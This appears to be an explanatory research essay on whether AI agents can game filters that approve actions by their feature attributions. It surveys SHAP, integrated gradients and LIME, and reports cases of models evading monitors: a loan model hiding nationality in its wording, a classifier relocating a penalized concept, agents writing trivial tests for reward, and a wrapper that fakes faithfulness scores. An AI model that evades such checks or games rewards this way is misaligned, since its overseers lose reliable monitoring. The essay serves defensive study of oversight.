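# Can an AI agent learn to game a filter that approves actions by their explanations?

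## How an explanation-based action filter decides

An explanation filter is a check on an AI agent that lets an action through only if an explanation of the action meets a stated rule. The agent might be a language model that reads email and makes payments, or a program that divides radio capacity among phone networks. The explanation is usually a list of scores showing how much each part of the agent's input contributed to the choice of action. A rule might require that the user's request contributed more than anything else, or that a job applicant's gender contributed nothing. The open question is whether an agent trained or selected under such a filter can end up passing it while still doing what the filter's designers wanted to prevent. The answer depends on the details of how the filter reaches its decision.

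### Why look at reasons at all

Most safeguards on software, such as spending limits and lists of permitted recipients, check only the action itself. They fail when a bad action looks the same as a good one. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for agents that use software tools, gives an example. A user tells an assistant to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt, and the assistant takes a brand-new account number from the file. The user asked for a payment, but the number may come from an ordinary line of the bill or from a planted sentence that orders the assistant to pay somebody else. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is known as indirect prompt injection. A spending limit would not catch it here, because the limit does not check where the action came from.

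*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) turns this into a general requirement that every action must trace back causally to an instruction from an authenticated user, not to content that someone else injected. It makes an exception for delegation, so if the user tells the agent to follow a recipe on a web page, the recipe's steps count as authorized within that scope.

Hiring is an example with no attacker. A model that screens résumés may give a candidate a low score for lack of experience or because of the candidate's gender. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that somebody who reads the résumé will notice any mention of gender but cannot tell, without looking inside the model, whether it affected the score. The paper calls such dependence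 "reliance". A model relies on a feature if changing the feature would change the model's output. A model can also represent a feature without relying on it. The screening model may well encode the applicant's gender, and the rule is only that the score must not depend on it.

Ordinary training does little to secure this, because the training objective measures results and many different models reach the same result. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a coding agent that passes its tests by solving the problem may earn the same reward as one that passes by reading the test file. Anyone who wants only the first agent has to add a condition that isn't part of the score.

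### The filter as a formula

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving feedback. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent is in a state s, described by a set of features. It takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. For an assistant built on a language model, the state is all the text in the model's input (the user's request, the developer's instructions, web pages and tool outputs), and an action is a message or a tool call, such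 as a payment.

An explanation filter then has this form:

allow action a in state s only if g(φ(π, s, a)) ≤ τ

Here φ is the explanation, a list of contributions. The function g measures how badly the explanation violates the rule as a single number, and τ is the largest violation the designer will accept. For the résumé screener, g could be the absolute value of the contribution from gender, with τ close to zero.

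A spending limit, written the same way, would depend only on s and a and would give every agent the same verdict on the same payment. The explanation filter also depends on the agent's policy, so it can pass a payment that one agent proposes and block the identical payment from another. But the policy affects the verdict only through φ, so any change to the agent that leaves φ unchanged also leaves the verdict unchanged.

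Fel and colleagues state a rule of the same form for a whole model: minimize the task error subject to ω ≤ ε, where ω is the violation and ε the tolerance. For reliance on an unwanted concept, such as gender, ω is the average over inputs of the concept's squared contribution. Because ω is an average, the rule guarantees less about any one decision. A model can meet the limit and still rely heavily on gender in a few cases. A filter that checks each action separately would have stopped those cases.

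The designer also has to choose the right quantity to explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent at a road junction where left and right are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a certain road sign, and right otherwise. The sign fully explains the turn but contributes nothing to the agent's performance, since both routes are optimal. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. A filter on reasons needs an explanation of behaviour, so φ must divide up π(a | s) itself. If φ divided up the expected reward instead, the road sign would score zero, and a filter that forbids using the sign would approve an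 agent that follows the sign every time.

### A payment, worked through

Suppose an assistant scores each possible action and makes a payment when the payment's score is high enough. The score is the sum of two contributions, one from the user's request and one from a web page the assistant has opened. The rule requires at least half of the score to come from the request. In the formula above, φ is the pair of contributions, g is the web page's share of the total, and τ is 0.5.

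If the request contributes 0.6 and the page 0.3, the request's share is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%, and the filter approves the payment. If the request contributes 0.2 and the page 0.7, the request's share is 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%, and the filter blocks the payment. Because the total is 0.9 in both cases, the assistant is equally inclined to make either payment. If the recipient and amount are also the same, no check on the action or on the strength of the assistant's preference would distinguish the two payments.

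Even here the choice of g matters, because contributions can be negative when part of the input counts against an action. Suppose the request contributes 0.5, one web page 0.7 and a second page −0.4. The total is 0.8, so the request's share is 62.5% and the payment passes, although the first page contributed more than the request. A rule that compares the request with each outside passage in turn would catch this. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies roughly this rule to real agents.

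### Where the contributions come from

In the payment example, the contributions were given. A real model computes its score through millions or billions of operations, and an attribution method has to divide that score among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the common methods into one notation. The score to be explained is f(x), here the agent's probability (or log-probability) of taking the action, and the features of the input are x₁, …, x_d. Many methods also require a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of all features, such as a black image or an empty text.

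The cheapest attribution is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

It measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes slightly. A close relative, gradient × input, multiplies this slope by the size of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much a feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for other models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and the gradient times the input both assign x a score of zero, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

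Their remedy is integrated gradients, which follows the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along the path from "absent" to "present" by the distance travelled. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A filter that works with shares of a total needs something like this property, since otherwise the contributions have no fixed total.

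A different family of methods takes features away and watches the score. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describes a broad class of explanation methods that all simulate the removal of features and differ in how they remove them, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarize the result. Leave-one-out removal is the simplest:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

The filter measures how far the score drops after removing one feature while keeping the rest. This is easy with a language-model agent, because one can delete a passage from the text and recompute the probability of the action.

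Removing one thing at a time has a blind spot, which a voting example from Beechey and colleagues brings out. A parliament has 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. If all three vote in favour, the motion still passes when any single party drops out, so leave-one-out gives each of them a contribution of zero to a motion that passed. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by considering every possible group of the other players:

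φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. If the features are added one by one in random order, φᵢ is how much the score rises on average when feature i is added. In the parliament, each party gets one third, including the small one, because any two parties make a majority.

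Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this into everyday use in machine learning under the name SHAP. They define v(S) as the expected score given only the features in S. They also proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions add up to the actual output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before in every combination. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because d features have 2^d subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, most software estimates the values from samples, often using filled-in inputs that would never occur in real use, which has consequences for filters.

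LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does not divide up the model's score directly. It switches random subsets of the features off, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them by choosing the φ's that minimize

Σ over z of w(z) · ( f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ )² + a penalty for complexity

Each z is a string of ones and zeros that marks which features are on, and the weight w(z) is larger for variants closer to the original input. The contribution φᵢ is the coefficient of feature i in a linear model that approximates the original model only near this input. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what actually produced the output. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on simple models that use at most ten features for any prediction, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those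 features.

All these methods agree on the payment example, at least if LIME runs without its complexity penalty, because the score is a plain sum and each source is either present or absent. They disagree once the sources interact. Suppose a payment needs both the user's request and an account number from the web page, so that the score is x₁ · x₂, with both equal to 1 when present. With a baseline where both are absent, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each source 1/2. The gradient, gradient × input and leave-one-out give each source 1, which adds up to 2 even though the score is 1. LIME, again without the penalty, gives each source between 1/2 and nearly 1, depending on the sample weights. Under every method the request gets half of the total, so the payment just passes.

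Sarpong and Commey use this same function and change only the baseline, to one where the first feature is already present and only the second is missing. Integrated gradients now gives (0, 1). Under the half-and-half rule, the request's share falls from 50% to 0% and the filter blocks the payment, even though the model, input and action are the same. Both answers are valid for their baselines. The first baseline is a situation where nobody had asked for anything, and the second is one where the user had asked but the page was blank. A rule such as "at least half from the request" must therefore also specify the attribution method and the baseline. Otherwise, someone who can choose them afterwards can determine some of the verdicts.

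### Three uses of the same check

A developer can choose to use the check only at run time, after the policy has been trained. When the agent proposes an action, the filter computes φ and g, then approves the action, refuses it, passes it to a person, or has the agent try again on cleaned-up input. Kim and colleagues' filter works this way, and so does *AttriGuard* (2026), which compares a proposed tool call with what a shadow copy of the agent does. The filter's verdicts don't change the agent's weights.

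The same measure of violation can instead become part of training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized a model's input gradients selectively, in one version on the basis of expert annotations, so that the model would have to find its answers elsewhere. Fel and colleagues write the general recipe as

L = R + λω

where R is the ordinary task error, ω the violation and λ the weight of the penalty. The hard limit has gone. Training now trades violation against task error at the rate λ sets, and, as Fel and colleagues note, a finite λ need not enforce the original limit exactly. A model trained in this way may still break the rule wherever breaking it lowers the task error by more than the penalty costs.

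In reinforcement learning, the extra term goes into the reward. Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing*, trained agents to divide the capacity of a simulated radio station among three virtual networks. The reward was r + μ · r_XRL, where r measures the quality of the allocation, μ is a weight, and r_XRL is computed from the agents' SHAP values. The second term grows when a few features carry most of the attribution and shrinks when many features share it evenly. It therefore rewards explanations that look decisive, regardless of which features dominate, so an agent that based everything on a forbidden feature would receive it in full unless the reward also included a rule against using that feature.

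Finally, people can use the check to choose among finished models. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw posts and learned to use accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism class. The other was trained on a cleaned version of the data. The first was more accurate on held-out posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the wrong one. People recruited online, who knew nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of at most six words each for a handful of documents, and most of them picked the classifier that did better on the web pages.

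In a companion experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students also saw which parts of the pictures the classifier used, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. In these experiments, explanations helped people decide whether to accept or reject a model. But this was the easy case, because nobody had trained the newsgroup classifiers or the wolf classifier to produce acceptable explanations, or searched through many models for one that did.

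## What counts as gaming, and the argument that it will happen

The newsgroup and husky classifiers came to rely on irrelevant features by accident. But an agent under an explanation filter may face optimization pressure, meaning training, selection or repeated attempts that favour whatever passes the filter. Whether that pressure leads to gaming depends first on how gaming is defined.

### A definition

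People adapt to decision rules too. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that screens applicants partly by their open-source contributions. An applicant who learns this may contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicant's score and skill both rise, which Miller and colleagues call improvement. If skilled people contribute more but contributing builds no skill, only the score rises, which is gaming. The applicant behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which one has happened. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is as hard as working out which features cause which.

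For an explanation filter, the verdict corresponds to the score, and whatever the filter was meant to secure corresponds to the skill. V(π) is the amount of excluded reliance or behaviour in the policy π, such as how much a résumé screener's scores would change if the applicants' gender changed. An agent games the filter if optimization pressure causes its actions to pass (g(φ(π, s, a)) ≤ τ) while V(π) stays above what the designers would accept. In honest compliance, the pressure also causes the actions to pass, but V(π) falls to an acceptable level.

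### Errors, attacks and deceptive owners

A filter can also approve a bad action by mistake, even when the agent is under no pressure to pass. Such errors can be hard to tell from gaming, as an experiment in *MONA* (2025) illustrates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a language model to decide simulated loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the task so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

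With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, its rewrite described a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, performance fell sharply, so the decisions did depend on nationality.

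One run suggests that the monitor's failure here was closer to a filter error than to gaming, despite appearances. In that run the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and encoded it in the wording. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably tended not to mention nationality even before training. The reward for good loan decisions taught it to use nationality, but the penalty apparently did little to make it hide this. The difference matters to a designer because taking the filter's verdict out of the reward can help against gaming but would have done nothing here.

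In a third-party attack, such as indirect prompt injection, the attacker optimizes and the agent's policy doesn't change. Agents also do harm when nobody attacks them. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agent runs, 430 of them unsafe, in which the user, the tools and the environment were all benign. In one example, an agent reschedules a meeting, skips the check on the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. That is an ordinary mistake, and it would count as gaming only if selection for passing a filter had produced it.

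Finally, a model's owner may choose an explanation or model that makes an unfair model look fair, which is known as fairwashing. The owner searches for one that will pass, and the agent need not have learned anything.

### Why intent is not part of it

The definition does not mention what the agent wants. Fel and colleagues say "circumvention" where others say "obfuscation", because obfuscation suggests an intent to conceal and they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation". Backpropagation calculates how each of a neural network's weights should change to reduce the error. If a penalty blocks one way of reducing the error, the weights change in whatever other way still reduces it.

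One of their experiments used an image classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds. The background always matched the bird in the training pictures, so the classifier could succeed by relying on the background. The researchers penalized reliance on the internal direction that encoded the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network gradually shifted to encoding the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover. The definition counts this as gaming without assuming that the classifier meant to hide anything. It also covers an agent that does mean to deceive, and investigators don't have to prove that intent.

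### How completely a test can be gamed

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) formally measure how far a test of language models' explanations for their own answers can be gamed. A common check on these explanations is the Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023. The tester inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, looks for that word in the explanation. In one case, inserting "greyish" before "building" moved a model from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, but its explanation did not mention the word.

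Let I = 1 if the inserted word changes the answer, and E = 1 if the explanation mentions the word. The test's score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions:

score = P(E = 1 | I = 1)

A test is α-gameable on a dataset if some model can reach an expected score of at least α, in the limit of unlimited data, while E and I are statistically independent. Independence means that the explanations carry no information about which insertions mattered.

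Siegel and colleagues prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable on every dataset, so a model can get a perfect score with uninformative explanations. The model only has to repeat the whole input as its explanation, which then mentions every inserted word, including those that changed the answer. The model in the proof also guesses its answers at random, but a competent model could use the same trick equally well.

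Scoring the correlation between E and I closes this loophole, because independent quantities have a correlation of zero. The paper proves that two tests of this kind are at most 0-gameable. A third test, which compares how often explanations mention decisive and irrelevant words, is at most 0.5-gameable, and 0.5 is the lowest score it can give.

These theorems rule out only the crudest gaming. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a test might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts only those. It might also learn to explain itself faithfully except where human annotators would disapprove of its real reasons. A filter is meant to stop that kind of model, but the model could still score well on a correlation test.

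Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked two other measures of faithfulness. Both apply to explanations that highlight the most important words of a text. With c for the model's confidence in its answer on the full text, they are:

comprehensiveness = c − (confidence without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = (confidence with only the highlighted words) − c

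Higher is better for both scores, and their sum cannot exceed 1. Computing them requires running the model on cut-up texts. These are off-distribution queries, meaning inputs that an explanation method creates and that would not occur in real use. The researchers added a wrapper to an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper detected cut-up texts and gave whatever outputs raised the scores. It passed whole documents to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for those documents stayed the same.

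On film reviews, the average sum of the two scores rose from 0.14 to 0.78. On a set of yes/no questions, it rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and with LIME explanations it reached the maximum of 1. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.77 on the film reviews, compared with 0.37 for the best real method without it.

The two measures grade explanation methods and do not approve actions, but a filter that computes its attributions by removing parts of the input makes the same kind of query. However, people who knew the measures designed this wrapper, so it shows that a gaming model exists, not that training would produce one. Hsia and colleagues also do not count all optimization of a metric as gaming, since inspiring people to optimize is "the very purpose of a benchmark". If a higher score had required more faithful explanations, pursuing it would have been honest compliance.

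### Three hard cases

Suppose a screener stops using gender but starts giving weight to part-time work, which is more common among women. Whether it has complied depends on what counts as a proxy, and *What is Proxy Discrimination?* finds no agreement on that.

This 2022 survey compares several definitions, some based on statistics and others on causes or intentions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires that the proxy perfectly predict the protected attribute and have a causal effect on the output. Part-time work would not qualify, because it predicts gender only loosely. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) instead lets people choose which consequences of the protected attribute to label as proxies, and requires that changing a proxy's value leave the prediction unchanged.

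*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses a definition by Prince and Schwarcz that is more useful for a filter. They count a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to that outcome, but not if it merely correlates with the attribute. This suggests comparing applicants of the same gender. If those with more programming experience still do better in the job, experience predicts performance independently of gender, and a screener that starts using it has complied. If part-time work doesn't predict performance within either gender, it was only standing in for gender, and a screener that started using it under pressure from the filter has gamed the filter.

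A different screener might stop representing gender at all. It then couldn't rely on gender, so this is honest compliance with a rule against relying on it. Removing the representation may be more than the designers want, since a model that has to refuse harmful requests, for example, must be able to recognize them. Confirming that the feature is gone is a harder problem. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activations.

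In the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues applied an erasure method called LEACE to one layer of the network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original probe for the background then scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could read the background again. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Changing the feature and checking whether the output changes is a better test.

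In the last case, every step of a harmful plan has an acceptable explanation. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, collects tasks in which steps that look reasonable in isolation add up to damage such as unauthorized access. Farquhar and colleagues produced a milder example by training an agent to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, better tests.

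If the designers only wanted each step to have a proper reason, such an agent has complied with a rule that was too narrow. If they wanted to prevent the bad outcome, it has gamed the filter. In that case, V(π) has to cover the whole run, even though the filter judges one action at a time.

Checking the parts more carefully does not solve this. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone, because the goal needs capabilities from both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using matched pairs of policies, in which each policy is safe with every partner except its match. A list of approved policies that allows all the safe pairs must therefore allow the dangerous ones too. Most of that paper's results about programs that run in pieces also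 apply to a single agent.

A filter can do better if it remembers the agent's earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records these actions where the agent cannot alter them and blocks forbidden combinations. Suppose every prohibited outcome requires a particular pair of action types, such as reading private files and sending data outside. If the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one required pair for each outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of them. This guarantee holds only if the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and if the system checks actions one at a time. Outcomes the designers did not think of remain possible.

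### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting gaming rests on four premises about a particular filter, agent and training process:

1. Room: some policies pass the filter and still misbehave.
2. Reach: training, selection or repeated tries can find them.
3. Payoff: they score better than honest policies.
4. Persistence: the filter's keepers do not notice.

If the first three premises hold, the search will tend to settle on a gaming policy, and persistence then keeps that policy in use. If any one premise is false in a given setting, the argument fails only for that setting.

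Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, illustrate room with a thought experiment. A system with a faithful and convincing explanation is replaced by one that decides differently but keeps the same explanation, which is then as convincing as before but no longer true. Refuting room would require a proof that no available policy can do this, meaning that g(φ) ≤ τ always keeps V(π) within acceptable limits. Fel and colleagues have a proof of this kind for a narrow case. If a model's output is a linear function of its internal activations plus a constant, all the attribution measures they consider are zero exactly when the output does not depend on the penalized direction. But the proof covers only that direction, and their bird classifier moved the background information to a different direction.

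Reach needs different evidence, because training may never find a gaming policy that an expert can build. The best refutation would take a filter with a known gaming policy, train many agents under strong pressure to pass it, and find that none of them ends up gaming it. A few runs without gaming would be weak evidence if the real agent will face far more training or many more tries. An agent's starting tendencies also matter. The loan model was already reluctant to mention nationality, which probably shaped which strategies it explored.

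Gaming has no payoff when an honest policy scores at least as well as any gaming policy the search can find. Miller and colleagues model a person as choosing the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score after the change minus the cost of making it. In one of their examples, the score depends only on a symptom of quality, but people still improve because changing the cause and the symptom together has a lower cost than faking the symptom alone. Likewise, a flawed filter can produce honest agents if gaming it has a higher cost than complying.

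Experiments support this. Fel and colleagues trained a language model on a number puzzle in which it could find the target by opening a forbidden file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in a stated range. Either method could earn the full reward. After ordinary training, the model opened the file every time. When training included a penalty based on the model's internal activations, it almost never opened the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The loan data offered no such honest alternative, because the model could exceed roughly 70% only by using nationality.

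In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also trained agents whose first step earned no reward from the success of the second. These agents could still write trivial tests, and they tried some, but did not adopt them. The only difference was that trivial tests no longer increased the reward for the first step.

We can learn little from ordinary tasks about whether an agent would benefit from gaming a filter. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. But they used common-sense questions, where a model's real reasons are probably ones that people would accept anyway, so the models lost nothing by being honest.

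Persistence fails if the keepers have a check that exposes the problem and that training did not optimize against. In the loan experiment, changing the nationality was enough to expose it. In most settings that Fel and colleagues tried, a probe trained afresh on the model after its further training could still detect the concept, sometimes after the original probe had become unreliable. So whether gaming stays hidden depends partly on how much checking the keepers do.

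Long runs are harder to check. On records that Wang and colleagues assembled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but only 36 at finding the faulty steps and naming the exact type of failure. No model they tested reached 37 on that second task. Nobody had trained those agents to get past a checker. The filter's own pass rate can't be used to detect gaming either, because it rises whether the agents are complying with the filter or gaming it.

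## Why different behaviour can carry the same explanation

An attribution gives one number per feature, while a model has an output for every possible input, so many models must share any given attribution. With the most widely used methods, models that share an attribution can still behave differently in ways that matter to a filter's designers, as the first premise, room, requires.

### Two functions, one attribution

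Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on a single feature x, their savings on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values are equally common. Compare two possible models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 0.25 if x < 0.5, and 1.5 − x if x ≥ 0.5

Both models give an applicant with x = 0.75 a score of 0.75. Both also have an average score of 0.5 (for g, the lower half of the range adds 0.125 to the average and the upper half adds 0.375). If the baseline is the average over all applicants, completeness requires the contributions to add up to the score minus 0.5. There is only one feature, so its contribution is 0.25 under either model.

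If the applicant saves more and reaches x = 0.85, the score under f rises by 0.1, to 0.85, and the score under g falls by 0.1, to 0.65. Someone who knows the applicant's score and its attribution still can't tell whether more savings would help or hurt.

A different baseline would separate these two models. If the baseline is an applicant with no savings, f gets an attribution of 0.75 and g gets 0.5. But it is easy to find another pair that this baseline doesn't separate. Let h(x) = 2x below 0.5 and 1.5 − x from 0.5 up. Because h is continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(0.75) = 0.75, integrated gradients gives it 0.75, the same as f. Between x = 0.75 and x = 0.85, h also falls by 0.1.

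An attribution of zero is no more reliable. At x = 0.5, with the average as the baseline again, f's attribution for savings is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although its score follows savings exactly. A filter that required savings to contribute nothing would approve the decision about this applicant. It would block f on nearly everybody else, so an agent could game the filter this way on single actions, but not yet with a whole policy.

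### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness again fixes the total of the contributions, here as the model's output minus its average over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

Here X′ is an input drawn from the baseline distribution, which may consist of a single input. "Linear" describes the method, not the model. What matters for the proof is how the method treats a model that is a sum of separate parts, one per feature:

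f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A linear method gives feature j the contribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP are complete and linear.

The task in the theorem is to infer something about the model's behaviour near x from the attribution. Take two hypotheses, that a small increase in a feature raises the output and that it lowers the output. A decision rule looks at the attribution and picks one, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The conclusion is that, for every such rule,

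specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin reaches this limit (0.5 + 0.5), and so does always answering "raises" regardless of the attribution (1 + 0).

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of x in question. It also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, which means roughly that a model can behave one way near x and be adjusted freely elsewhere. Functions made of a few straight pieces, such as h, are flexible enough, and neural networks can easily represent them.

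In simplified form, the proof goes like this. Consider only models that are sums of one-feature parts. Linearity then allows us to look at one feature at a time, and completeness fixes its contribution as the value of its part at x minus the part's average. Choose any behaviour you like for the part near x. Let q be the share of the baseline that falls in this neighbourhood, a the part's average there, and b its average everywhere else. Writing f for the part, we get

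φ = f(x) − qa − (1 − q)b

The value of b has no effect on what happens near x, so we can set it to produce whatever attribution we want:

b = (f(x) − qa − φ) / (1 − q)

This is where g came from. Its upper half slopes downward, with q = 0.5 and a = 0.75. To get an attribution of 0.25, the lower half has to average (0.75 − 0.375 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.25.

So for any attribution, there is a rising model and a falling model that both have it. A decision rule that uses only the attribution must output "raises" with the same probability p for both. It is correct with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling model, and these probabilities add up to 1.

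If the output is a probability, b has to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some attributions, but not many. With f(x) = a = 0.75 and a neighbourhood that holds 5% of the baseline, rising and falling models can both still have any attribution from about −0.24 to 0.71. Without any rule about behaviour near x, the range would be −0.25 to 0.75.

An explanation filter is a decision rule of this kind, because the policy affects the filter's decision only through φ. When the designers want to exclude policies that respond to a feature in a certain way near the current input, a filter based on SHAP or integrated gradients can't guarantee better results than random guessing if the policy may be any model in a rich class.

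This is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models in the class, including ones that no training process would ever produce, so a rule could fail on those and still do well on ordinary trained models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen many failures of attribution methods in practice. The methods therefore fail on more than contrived functions, though the proof alone doesn't show how often.

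### Which models and questions escape

Linear models are an exception, because the proof relies on a model being able to behave one way near x and another way elsewhere. If f(x) = wx + c, the attribution is w times the difference between x and the average, so dividing by that difference gives w, and with it the model's response to any change. (At the average the difference is zero, which is why f got an attribution of zero at x = 0.5.)

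Even a small model can lose this protection. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a model with only two yes/no features, which could stand for gender and having a degree in a hiring model. Women score 1 with or without a degree. Men score 1.5 with a degree and −0.5 without one. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.75.

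The model gives a woman a score of 1 whether or not she has a degree. For a woman who has one, SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can become known. If gender comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25, and the degree then adds nothing. If the degree comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1.25, a change of +0.5, and gender then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Gender therefore gets a SHAP value of 0, the average of +0.25 and −0.25, and the degree gets 0.25, the average of 0 and +0.5.

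A filter that requires gender to contribute nothing would approve this decision, even though a man with the same degree would have scored half a point more. The same calculation also gives gender a value of 0 for that man, and values of 0.5 and −0.5 for the two groups without degrees. The filter would therefore block the model's decisions about people without degrees and approve all its decisions about people with degrees.

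SHAP's value of zero is the correct average of the two changes, but the rule against using gender was about what would happen if only the applicant's gender were different.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as leave-one-out removal and the plain gradient. Leave-one-out removal can still miss a feature's influence, as the parliament example showed. The plain gradient does better on very local questions. At x = 0.75 it is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly distinguishes a model that rewards a little more saving from one that penalizes it.

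But the gradient gives only the slope at a single point. The function x + 0.001 · sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −4 and 6. A reader who saw only the slope could easily conclude that more savings lower the score. Because the slope changes so quickly, a tiny change in the input can also change the attribution completely.

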